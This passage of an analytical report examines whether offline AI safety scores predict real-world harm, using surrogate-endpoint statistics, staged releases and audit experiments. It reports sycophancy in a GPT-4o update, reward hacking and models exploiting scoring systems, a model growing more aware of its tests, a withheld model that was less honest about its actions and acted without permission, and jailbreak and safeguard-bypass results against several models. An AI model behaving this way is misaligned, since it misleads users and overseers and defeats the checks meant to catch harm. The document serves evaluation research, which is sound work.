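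They also learned the relationship from the earlier experiments and applied it to the later ones. The distributions of predictions and contexts in the two periods overlapped by only about 18 percent. Their formula gave a worst-case error of 3.3 for an effect that can't exceed 1, so the guarantee was useless. The actual error was at most 0.013 percentage points. Much of the change between the periods was a shift in click rates for all headlines, which cancels out when one headline is compared with another.

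Where human outcomes exist for past interventions, researchers can test Prentice's criterion. They fit μ on part of the data and check whether its predictions for the rest are right on average within each version. A clear error counts against the surrogate, provided μ fits the data well. But passing the test is weak evidence that the surrogate will work for a new intervention, which may affect people through a route that no earlier one used. Persson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation, though not a very convincing one, because the estimate was off by 40 percent for the familiar intervention and by 19 percent for the new one. The argument holds without the simulation, because data from older versions cannot reveal a kind of harm that first appears with a new feature.

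Persson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify a surrogate for a truly novel intervention without measuring human outcomes. They write that an experiment on model responses is "correct only by assumption", unlike an experiment on people, which is correct by design. That assumption is hardest to defend for the new interventions where skipping the human experiment would save the most.

### What an update changes

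Few updates change every part of a product, so a developer can ask which parts changed and whether they affect the relationship between the evaluation score and deployment outcomes.

| What changes | Does past validation plausibly carry over? |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Seldom, because new training can change the kind of failure as well as the number |
| System prompt | For small edits similar to ones already tested live |
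| Tools and scaffold | Only if the model receives the same information and can take the same actions |
| Safeguards | Only if the score covers the whole system, including its filters |
| Serving infrastructure | Yes, if the outputs stay the same, which the developer has to check |
| User mix | Yes, if the developer knows what people ask and adjusts for it |

New weights are the riskiest case, even within one model family. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less lazy, but also less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. A developer therefore can't assume that an old score applies to the next version. Users never received the model,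 so it is unknown whether the old relationship between score and harm would have held.

A developer can also change a model's safeguards without changing the model. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, more of the model's biology answers reached users, but a score for the model alone would have stayed the same. A score for the model and its filters together would at least have reflected the change.

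A change in users can alter the relationship between the failure rate and harm even if the product stays the same. Suppose 5 percent of conversations fail, whatever their topic, and harm follows 0.5 percent of failures about coding and 5 percent of failures about personal problems. If personal problems grow from 10 to 30 percent of use, and coding makes up the rest, the average risk after a failure rises from 0.95 to 1.85 percent. Harm almost doubles while the failure rate stays at 5 percent. A developer who had recorded topics as part of X could have predicted this, because the relationship within each topic has not changed.

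Medical researchers deal with comparability by limiting a surrogate to the treatments for which they have evidence. For colorectal cancer, for example, they make separate estimates for each class of treatment. Athey and colleagues similarly propose a "library" for social policy that records which early measurements have predicted long-term effects for each type of programme. An index that worked for many job-training programmes could then be used for the next one.

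A drug class is a better basis than a model family for extending a surrogate's validation to a new version or product. Drugs in one class usually act on the body in the same way, so researchers have a reason to expect the same relationship between surrogate and outcome. Two edits to a system prompt may be similar enough for a comparable argument, but successive models may have little in common beyond their name and developer.

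### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new version, including those of its behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who received it in a live A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong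 decision.

Nobody had measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching emotional reliance, but its release process tested for neither. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. The A/B test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use, none of which distinguishes a helpful reply from a flattering one.

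A live test can correct the errors of an offline score only if it measures the right outcome. People's immediate ratings of GPT-4o were also a surrogate for whether the model was good for them. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The ratings had also been a reasonable surrogate before the update. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the update added users' ratings as a reward in training, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. After that, a high rating could mean that the model had learned to please users. The A/B test was a poor independent check because it relied partly on the same kind of rating used to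 train the model.

OpenAI had tested changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes may have caused the sycophancy in combination. If so, even a sound validation of each change would not have covered the update. OpenAI also says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Flattery does more damage to someone deciding whether to stop a treatment than to someone naming a pet, so the same rate of sycophantic replies had probably become more harmful.

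OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full release, changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The case is strong evidence that the checks missed a serious change in behaviour. It can't show how much harm resulted, because OpenAI's account includes no rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update and no estimate of how many people were harmed.

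### Three changes to Claude Code

A year later, Anthropic had a comparable failure that did not involve new weights. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, its programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users disliked the trade, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7.
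- On March 26, it introduced a change that was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion then happened on every turn, and the model kept forgetting why it had done things.
- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3 percent drop, and the company removed the line on April 20.

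The reasoning-effort change is the mildest of the three failures. The tests had detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. The score for the system prompt was wrong because the first set of evaluations was too narrow. The bug is the most worrying for anyone who relies on offline tests, since it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. It passed human and automated code reviews, automated tests and trial use by staff, and finding the cause took more than a week.

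These failures affected programming quality, and Anthropic reports no harm to safety. But a safety instruction can also get lost in a long session, and a test that starts each task in a new session would not detect this. Similarly, OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.4 underestimated calculator hacking because of differences in the surrounding software.

The three changes also reached different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found this hard to distinguish from the normal variation in complaints. A developer who tries to match scores with outcomes month by month will have the same difficulty whenever updates overlap.

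### The same model in a different scaffold

A scaffold is the software that controls what a model sees, which tools it can use and how its outputs are combined. Most safety benchmarks test the model without one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on the same questions, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions came from benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal. The models were available in February 2026 and included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

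In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the second, a copy of the model criticises the model's first answer, which the model may then revise. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and then combines the answers.

| | Safe answers, all models and benchmarks | Change from direct questions |
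|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

Gringras decided in advance to treat scores less than 2 points apart as equivalent. ReAct and the critic met that standard, but map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Individual models and behaviours changed much more than the averages did. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4, an open-weight model from Meta, by 18.8, while the average over the models hardly moved. The critic looks harmless in the table, but it reduced accuracy on bias questions whose answer is in the text from 84.9 to 67.9 percent. So a developer can't learn how a scaffold affects one model from its average effect on several, and a small change in a combined score doesn't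 mean that each kind of behaviour stayed the same.

Part of the loss under map-reduce comes from the test format. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually removed the answer options before the model worked on the parts. When Gringras restored the options for a sample of 200 questions, four of the models recovered between 40 and 91 percent of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The surrogate index requires S to measure the same thing in the old and new data. Scores with and without the scaffold do not clearly meet that requirement, because the scaffold usually hid the answer options even though the questions were identical.

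The study measures scores but not deployment outcomes, so it doesn't show whether users of a map-reduce product receive more harmful replies, or whether the direct or the scaffolded score would better predict those replies. The scaffolds were simple versions written for the experiment, and Gringras built them mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. With Opus excluded, the loss under map-reduce was 5.6 points. The results still give a developer good reason to test each model in the scaffold that users will get, and to doubt that a relationship between scores and outcomes found in one scaffold holds in another.

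### Training and selecting on the score

In all these cases the developer could have broken the relationship by accident. Developers also put it under pressure deliberately, by using scores to choose between models and to train them. According to Goodhart's law, which comes from economic policy, a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, use an existing division of the problem into four types:

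- Regressional: the candidate with the highest score owes part of it to luck or to quirks of the test.
- Extremal: training pushes the score beyond the range in which anyone has checked what it means.
- Causal: training changes something that used to accompany good behaviour without causing it, such as an apologetic tone.
- Adversarial: someone, or the model itself, exploits the way the score works.

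Ulurmak and Kurban caution that a gap between score and target does not by itself reveal which type is at work.

Choosing a model for its high safety score is enough to make that score too optimistic. Suppose real differences in safety account for half of the variance in scores among candidate models, and quirks of the test account for the other half. If both follow a normal distribution, the top scorer's real lead over the average candidate will be about half its measured lead. The best score is typically 1.5 standard deviations above average with 10 candidates and 2.5 with 100. The top scorer among 100 is therefore safer on average than the top scorer among 10, but its score also exaggerates its safety by more.

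Training can do worse, because it can create failures that the test does not detect. In this invented example, a grader catches every obviously harmful reply and misses every subtle one:

| Per 1,000 replies | Obvious harm | Subtle harm | Measured failure rate | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 8% | 10% |
| After some training | 40 | 20 | 4% | 6% |
| After heavy training | 5 | 60 | 0.5% | 6.5% |

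In the early stage, the score is an excellent surrogate because the true rate falls by one point for each point the measured rate falls. A developer who extrapolated from that relationship would predict a true rate of 2.5 percent after heavy training. The actual rate is 6.5 percent, slightly higher than before the last stage, even though the measured rate is at its lowest.

OpenAI has documented a harmless case of a training reward with unintended effects. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score replies higher if they mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy replies averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other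 replies. The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without it. Users and staff noticed the habit, but no evaluation score had dropped.

The GPT-4o update is a more serious example of the same process. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a METR report on frontier models that exploited the scoring system or visible test cases instead of completing their task. The anti-scheming training of o3 may be another example, since it made the model both better behaved in tests and more aware of them. None of these cases includes both an offline safety score and a measured rate of harm over the course of training. Optimisation probably makes safety scores less valid, but a developer can't tell from these cases by how much.

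Athey and colleagues suggest using several surrogates together. In their example, an advertiser learns from informative advertisements that clicks go with purchases, then uses clicks to judge other advertisements. Clickbait would score well without producing sales. Also counting the time people spend on the website would probably reduce the error. The same reasoning favours several safety tests over one, as long as the same flaw doesn't raise the score on all of them. For GPT-4o, OpenAI had users' ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and data on how much they used the model, but a flattering model can do well on all three.

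## Does a score hold when users try to make the model fail?

A safety score can become a less reliable guide to deployment outcomes when developers train and select models on it. It can also become less reliable when some users try to make the model fail. These users can reword a refused request, try again, and tell others what works.

In the arrhythmia trial, unlike in AI deployment, no patient searched for the conditions under which flecainide kills, and one patient's death did not make the drug more dangerous for the next. The usual methods for validating a surrogate rely on both being true.

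### Requests that depend on the model

A model's failure rate in live use depends on how it responds to each request and on how often people send that request:

live failure rate = sum over all requests x of P(failure | x, T) × P(x | T)

Running the same prompts on two versions of a model compares how the versions respond, but assumes that users would send both the same requests. OpenAI's replays of older conversations with GPT-5.4 suggest that this is an acceptable approximation for ordinary users. Attackers, however, choose their requests after seeing how a version responds, so they move towards the requests it handles worst.

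Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that change the data on which they are judged. Their example is a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that appear once a model θ is in use, and they distinguish two kinds of average loss:

- Performative risk, PR(θ), is the loss of model θ on D(θ), the data that θ itself brings about.
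- Decoupled performative risk, DPR(θ, θ′), is the loss of another model θ′ on D(θ).

Deployment simulation runs the new model on conversations that people had with the old one, so it estimates something like the second quantity, but users of the new model will experience the first. The attacks in those conversations were suited to the old model. A new model may resist all of them and still have weaknesses that nobody has had a chance to look for.

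Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data can settle on a stable model, one that is already the best choice for the data it produces. Among other conditions, the proof requires that a small change in the model cause only a small change in the data. Attackers could easily violate this condition, because if a small change opens a new hole, a large share of malicious requests may go through it soon after someone finds it. The framework also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed, but attackers know more about a model after a month than on its first day.

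*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that adversarial attacks can be seen as performative prediction. Some changes in attacks have outside causes, such as techniques that people first develop against another company's model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) combines both kinds of change in one framework, with a weight for how much of the data responds to the model. A developer who sees misuse rise after an update would need to know that weight to tell whether the update was responsible.

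### When one user's result changes another's

Statisticians call it interference when treating one person changes another person's outcome. For example, a vaccinated person also protects their neighbours, so comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people in one town can understate the vaccine's effect. A live test of an AI safeguard can instead overstate the safeguard's effect.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 attackers use a product and each gets one harmful reply a week. To test a new filter, the developer gives it to half of all accounts. It stops 100 of the attackers, who then open new accounts until they get one without the filter. The developer now records no harmful replies with the filter and 200 a week without it, so the filter seems to have removed the problem even though the total hasn't changed. The test also can't show what would happen if every account had the filter.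 The attackers might give up, find a way around it or go to a competitor.

### A lower average that is worse against attackers

An average failure rate can rank two models correctly for ordinary users and wrongly for attackers. In this invented example, an evaluator has 10,000 test prompts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that can fail | 1,000 | 2 |
| Failure rate on those prompts | 1% | 100% |
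| Average failure rate | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Average attempts to find a first failure at random | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Average attempts for each further failure | 100 | 1 |

Model B fails one-fifth as often as Model A for users who in effect draw prompts at random. But when someone finds a prompt that causes a failure and reuses it, B fails every time, while A fails once in a hundred tries.

An attacker who has to search blindly and wants only one harmful reply is still better off with A, which takes 1,000 attempts on average, compared with 5,000 for B. But B takes fewer attempts in total for 42 or more harmful replies, because each reply after the first takes one attempt on B and 100 on A. Attackers who share what they find need only one search between them, so the 42 replies can go to 42 different people.

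Very few attackers are enough to reverse the overall ranking. The two models have the same live failure rate if about one request in 1,240 comes from someone reusing a known failing prompt, and B is worse if the share is any higher.

The evaluator could have found the difference with little extra testing. Running every prompt once would produce about ten failures with A and two with B, which favours B. Rerunning each failed prompt 100 times would produce about one more failure per prompt with A and 100 with B.

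### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, a user has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63 percent chance in 100. Such a model offers little protection against someone willing to keep trying for an afternoon.

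Repeated attempts often aren't independent. Suppose an attacker picks one of the 10,000 prompts at random and sends it 100 times. With model B, the chance of success is 0.02 percent, the same as for a single attempt, because a prompt that doesn't work the first time never will. The formula would give 2 percent from B's average rate. With model A, the true chance is 6.3 percent and the formula gives 9.5 percent. The formula overstates the risk here because failures are concentrated in certain prompts, but it understates the risk when attackers learn from each refusal.

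The same problem affects how we read published success rates. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41 percent for adaptive prompt-injection attacks in coding tasks, against 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If these are rates per attempt and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once 56 percent of the time against Fable 5 and about 99 percent of the time against Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's fivefold advantage would shrink to less than twofold. If they are the shares of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the fivefold advantage holds for an attacker with 200 tries.

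Anthropic judged the underlying model broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 on its wider set of tests for attacks on agents, but the model also had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. The size of an improvement therefore depends on the test, even among tests of resistance to attack.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Single-turn attacks succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19 percent) and GPT-5.4 (2.74 percent), but multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.16 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68 percent against GPT-5.4. A developer relying on the single-turn test would have missed most of the difference between the two models. For eight of the 15 models, the single-turn and multi-turn success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

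For three Amazon models, however, the multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than the single-turn ones. An attacker who is free to adapt can always choose not to, so adapting can't by itself make a model harder to break. The two tests must have differed in some other way, such as the requests or the skill of the attacks, so Cisco's gaps are only a rough measure of what adapting adds. Cisco also found that the multi-turn success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 points lower with reasoning mode on, so someone who knows only the model's name could badly misjudge its resistance.

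### How much effort an attack takes

Because a persistent attacker may eventually succeed against any model, some testers measure how long that takes. The UK AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute reported finding one in every system it had tested. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

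In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to break the second's. The first break used an attack that was already public, while the second required a new one. Each figure comes from one evaluation, so luck and the tester's skill may explain part of the roughly 40-fold difference, but probably not most of it.

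The institute still found safeguards against other kinds of misuse much easier to bypass than those against biological misuse, and some recent systems were vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were hardly more robust (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes this to differences in how much work developers put into their defences.

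Later tests gave similar results. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version, so the six-hour result applies only to the earlier one.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calculates what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 across all domains and $24 for cybersecurity alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that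 finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

These prices are for a low-skill attacker. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the security of the whole group depends largely on the least secure model. If one model costs $58 to break, raising the price of breaking another from $14,000 to $100,000 matters only for abilities that the first model lacks.

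A successful attack gives an upper limit on the effort required to make a model fail. Developers would rather have a lower limit, which is much harder to establish. Barnett and Thiergart argue that misuse tests can provide reassurance only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators may have an advantage if they can work with a version that has no safety training, or retrain the model themselves. They would lose that advantage if someone stole the model's weights, and they don't have it with open-weight models, because attackers can make the same changes. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state.

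### Fable 5 after release

Anthropic says in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* that bug bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak before Claude Fable 5 was released on June 9, 2026. Outside red-teaming organisations also failed to find one.

Even after a failed search like this, the true rate could be as high as 3 discoveries per 1,000 hours. This figure comes from the same rule we used for failure-free conversations, which applies here if testers have the same chance of success in every hour. If 5,000 equally skilled people each spent an hour on the model after release, we could expect up to 15 discoveries, though probably fewer because many people would repeat one another's failed ideas.

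Within days, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Separately, Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1.

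Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration. This is a fair argument about harm, though Anthropic has the most to lose. Researchers at the US government's AI testing centre agreed that the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

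The bypass does not contradict the pre-release claim, because the claim was about universal jailbreaks and the bypass was narrow. But the narrow bypass was enough to take the product off the market for more than two weeks, and the bug bounty had not measured that kind of failure.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic already knew about this attack and trained the filter against it, so the 99 percent figure is almost no evidence of how well the filter will block the next attack.

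The company also proposed scoring the severity of jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many different tasks the technique unlocks, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can obtain it. Models A and B differ on the third criterion, where a jailbreak that needs many retries scores low and one that works on the first or second try scores high. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity" for Fable 5.1. The June statement was about universal jailbreaks, so the two aren't directly comparable.

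### Misuse that developers detect

FAR.AI writes that people have already used AI models to help plan terrorist attacks, design explosive devices and develop computer exploits. Developers also publish threat reports about misuse they have caught. These cases prove that misuse happens and can help evaluators decide what to test for, but they don't establish how often it happens.

A developer would need to know what share of attackers it caught to calculate a rate. Sixty banned accounts could be most of a product's attackers or a tiny fraction of them. A higher count may only reflect better detection, as with other harms that developers partly miss. A stronger safeguard could also raise the count, since attackers who need more attempts leave more traces.

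A developer with two separate ways of detecting misuse could try to estimate the total number of malicious accounts, as ecologists estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recatching animals. Suppose automated monitoring finds 50 malicious accounts, outside tips identify 40, and 10 accounts appear on both lists. Monitoring has then found a quarter of the accounts in the tips. If it finds a quarter of all malicious accounts, there are about 200. But both methods probably catch careless attackers more easily than careful ones, which would make the lists overlap too much and the estimate too low.

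### Bans and patches

The case for relying on adversarial tests is stronger when we consider what a developer can do after release. An attack that needs many attempts gives monitors many chances to notice it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability b, the chance of success before a ban is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × b)

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 5 percent chance of getting the account banned, an attacker has a 17 percent chance of succeeding before being banned, compared with 63 percent over 100 attempts without bans. Opening ten accounts raises the attacker's chance to 84 percent, so the benefit of bans depends on how hard it is to return after one.

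Bans do little for model B once the failing prompt is public, because the first attempt succeeds. But B is easy to repair, since blocking two prompts removes every failure in the example, while A has a small weakness spread over 1,000 prompts. Which model causes more harm therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer learns of a shared prompt and blocks it, which an offline score for the model alone doesn't measure.

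### Which adversarial score could be a surrogate?

| Score | Outcome it might predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate on typical requests | Bad outputs for people who aren't trying to cause them | Attackers concentrate on the worst requests |
| Worst case: whether a determined tester can break the model | Whether a determined group can misuse it | Most systems get the same result |
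| Effort to first failure | How many attackers succeed on their own | Methods spread, and attackers change models |

Worst-case performance is the natural measure when one successful attack could be catastrophic, but it is a poor surrogate for comparing releases. If testers break every system, the score never changes, so it can't predict changes in harm. Such a result is still a reason for developers not to rely on refusals alone.

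Effort to failure is more promising, because attackers differ in how much work they will do. Suppose 1,000 people want a harmful reply. All of them would work ten minutes to get it, but only 20 would work seven hours. Raising the required effort from ten minutes to seven hours cuts the number who succeed from 1,000 to 20. But if one of the 20 publishes the method, the other 980 only have to find it and copy it. Effort could be a reasonable surrogate for the number of people who break the model independently, but it would predict total misuse only if methods stayed private or the developer blocked them quickly.

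A successful jailbreak does not necessarily lead to harm. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or a novice may be unable to use it. Novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not need a jailbreak, and the models still gave them no clear advantage.

None of these measurements of effort is paired with a measured change in misuse, so a trial-level analysis isn't yet possible. Developers could more easily check effort against something they can observe, such as the time from release until someone reports a universal jailbreak. They would have to count only the time when attackers had access. On June 30, Anthropic could still say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the public had had access to it for only about three days.

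## How could an evaluation be validated and kept valid?

For most safety scores, as for attack effort, nobody has paired changes in the score with changes in the outcome. A developer could start collecting such pairs from small, frequent updates, where it can measure a live result within days. The pairs are useful as evidence only if the developer decides beforehand what it is predicting and how it will check the prediction.

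### A programme in seven steps

Suppose a developer wants to ship revisions of a health chatbot's system prompt on an offline score alone. It could earn the right to do so as follows:

1. Name the decision, the outcome and the intervention class. The decision is whether a revision may skip its live test. The outcome is the share of live conversations in which the chatbot gives dangerous advice about a medicine. The class is changes in the wording of the prompt, with the same model, tools and filters.
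2. Before each release, freeze the test requests, the grader and its instructions, and register a forecast of the live change with a margin of error.
3. Give the revision to a random half of users and measure the outcome the same way in both halves. Pharmacists who check a sample of replies should not know which version wrote them.
4. Publish each forecast next to its result, including the misses.
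5. Repeat this until there are enough pairs of effects, probably a hundred or more.
6. Use the pairs to set a threshold above which a revision may ship without a live test.
7. Withdraw the threshold when the class changes, for example when a new model replaces the old one, and start collecting again.

Keeping a test unchanged is hard because developers have good reasons to improve it. OpenAI, for example, improved its tests before it could check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. A developer that changes a test can still make fair comparisons by running the old and new versions side by side for a few releases.

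Publishing the evaluations that failed to predict the outcome helps keep readers from being misled by chance. If a developer tries 20 evaluations that have no relation to the outcome, it should expect about one to show a significant link at the usual 5 percent level. A reader who sees only that one will think it predicts the outcome.

For the sixth step, Schultzberg proposes a check on past changes that the team left out when fitting the threshold. The team predicts each change's outcome from its score, then fits a line through the observed outcomes against the predicted ones. If the predictions are sound, the line has an intercept of zero and a slope of one. If the slope were 0.5, a change predicted to improve the outcome by 2 points more than another would typically improve it by only 1 point more.

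The team should also log every version it scores, including the ones it discards. Shipped changes fail less often than the accepted limit allows only because most of them score well above the threshold. If staff revise each prompt until it barely passes, that margin will shrink.

### Why a threshold stops producing evidence

Once the team in Schultzberg's customer-support example starts using its threshold, it tests live only the changes that score between −3.02 and 2.94 points, so it learns outcomes only for those. Schultzberg proves that these outcomes are compatible with any failure rate, from 0 to 100 percent, among the changes shipped without a live test.

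The team can keep fitting a line to the middle group, and the threshold will stay correct if the relationship stays linear beyond 2.94 points. But the team can't check that with data from below 2.94 points. This is a problem because a change that exploits the grader may well produce an unusually large gain in the score.

Schultzberg simulated such a failure with a team that considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, each point of real gain in the score beyond 2 points slightly lowers the expected outcome instead of raising it. The team still ships about 19 changes per period, but the share that fail to improve the outcome rises from about 6 percent to 31 percent. The threshold was supposed to keep that share below 10 percent.

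Two easy forms of monitoring do not help. Watching the scores does not reveal the failure because they look the same as before. The results of live tests on the middle group change only slightly, and a statistical alarm based on them detected the failure in 1.7 percent of the simulated runs.

### Audit experiments

Schultzberg proposes live-testing a random share of the changes that would otherwise have shipped on their score. The share has to be random because, if staff picked the changes that worried them, the results would not represent the changes that pass the threshold.

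The team also knows what average improvement an audit should find. In the support example, changes above the threshold should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, compared with 0.05 for all changes. If the average for audited changes is persistently below 0.38, the threshold has stopped working.

In the simulation, auditing 40 percent of the shipped changes detected the failure in 96 percent of runs, typically 3.5 periods, or roughly 27 audits, after it began. Bad changes shipped after the failure fell from 59 per run to 23. Schultzberg also tried using the audit results to update the fitted line instead of as an alarm, but that left 31 bad changes per run. After the failure, no threshold on this score could have kept the error rate below 21 percent, so the right response was to go back to testing everything live.

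The threshold originally let the support team skip about 20 live tests per 100 changes, but auditing 40 percent of shipped changes reduces that to about 14. A lower audit rate would also work, but more slowly, and Schultzberg leaves the best rate open.

A developer that revises prompts every day could collect 27 audits in a few months. Collecting 27 audits of whole models would take about four years at the pace of Anthropic's Fable releases in 2026, even if the company audited every release. Developers should therefore run live tests on every major release.

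### Staged release and holdback groups

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users first and expands it if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from common failures. Suppose a product handles 100 million conversations a day and an update doubles the rate of some bad output from 10 to 20 per 100,000. If 1 percent of conversations go to the new version, the developer can expect about 200 bad outputs on the first day instead of 100, which is too large a difference to be chance. A full release would have produced 10,000 extra bad outputs that day.

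A small first stage gives very little protection against rare failures. If the update doubled a rate of 1 in 10 million, a month at 1 percent would produce about 6 cases instead of 3, and the developer would probably go ahead.

A staged release is a fair experiment only if the developer chooses the first users at random. Companies often start with vetted organisations, as Anthropic does with the less restricted Mythos models. This is sensible when the worry is misuse, but these organisations are unlikely to include the attackers or the vulnerable people who matter most for the outcome.

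A holdback group is a random set of users who keep the old version for weeks or months after everyone else has moved to the new one. It would fix a weakness in OpenAI's check of its forecasts, because both versions would serve users over the same period. It can also reveal harms that develop slowly, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, that a one-week test would miss.

A holdback requires the developer to keep running an old model, and if the new version is safer, people in the holdback group go without the improvement. Holdbacks are also useless for measuring determined misuse, because attackers can switch accounts.

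### Is it acceptable to randomise exposure?

Doctors generally accept a randomised trial when they do not know which treatment is better. An update that has passed its tests, and that the developer would otherwise give to everyone, meets that condition reasonably well. An audit that gives the update to half of users exposes half as many people as a full release. If experimenting on users is reckless, releasing the update to everyone without an experiment is more so. In the arrhythmia trial, many doctors had thought it unethical to give patients a placebo, but the placebo turned out to be the safer treatment.

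Auditing the changes that a score rejects is harder to justify. Schultzberg allows for this, because otherwise a team never finds out whether its test blocks good changes. A bad change to a support agent might annoy a few customers, but a developer releasing a version that failed a safety evaluation would be giving people something it expects to harm them. The developer could reasonably leave those changes untested and accept that the lower threshold rests on old evidence.

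For catastrophic misuse, a randomised trial would be indefensible because a biological weapon would endanger people who never agreed to the terms of service. It would also teach the developer almost nothing, since a trial small enough to be tolerable would almost certainly record no attacks with either version of the model.

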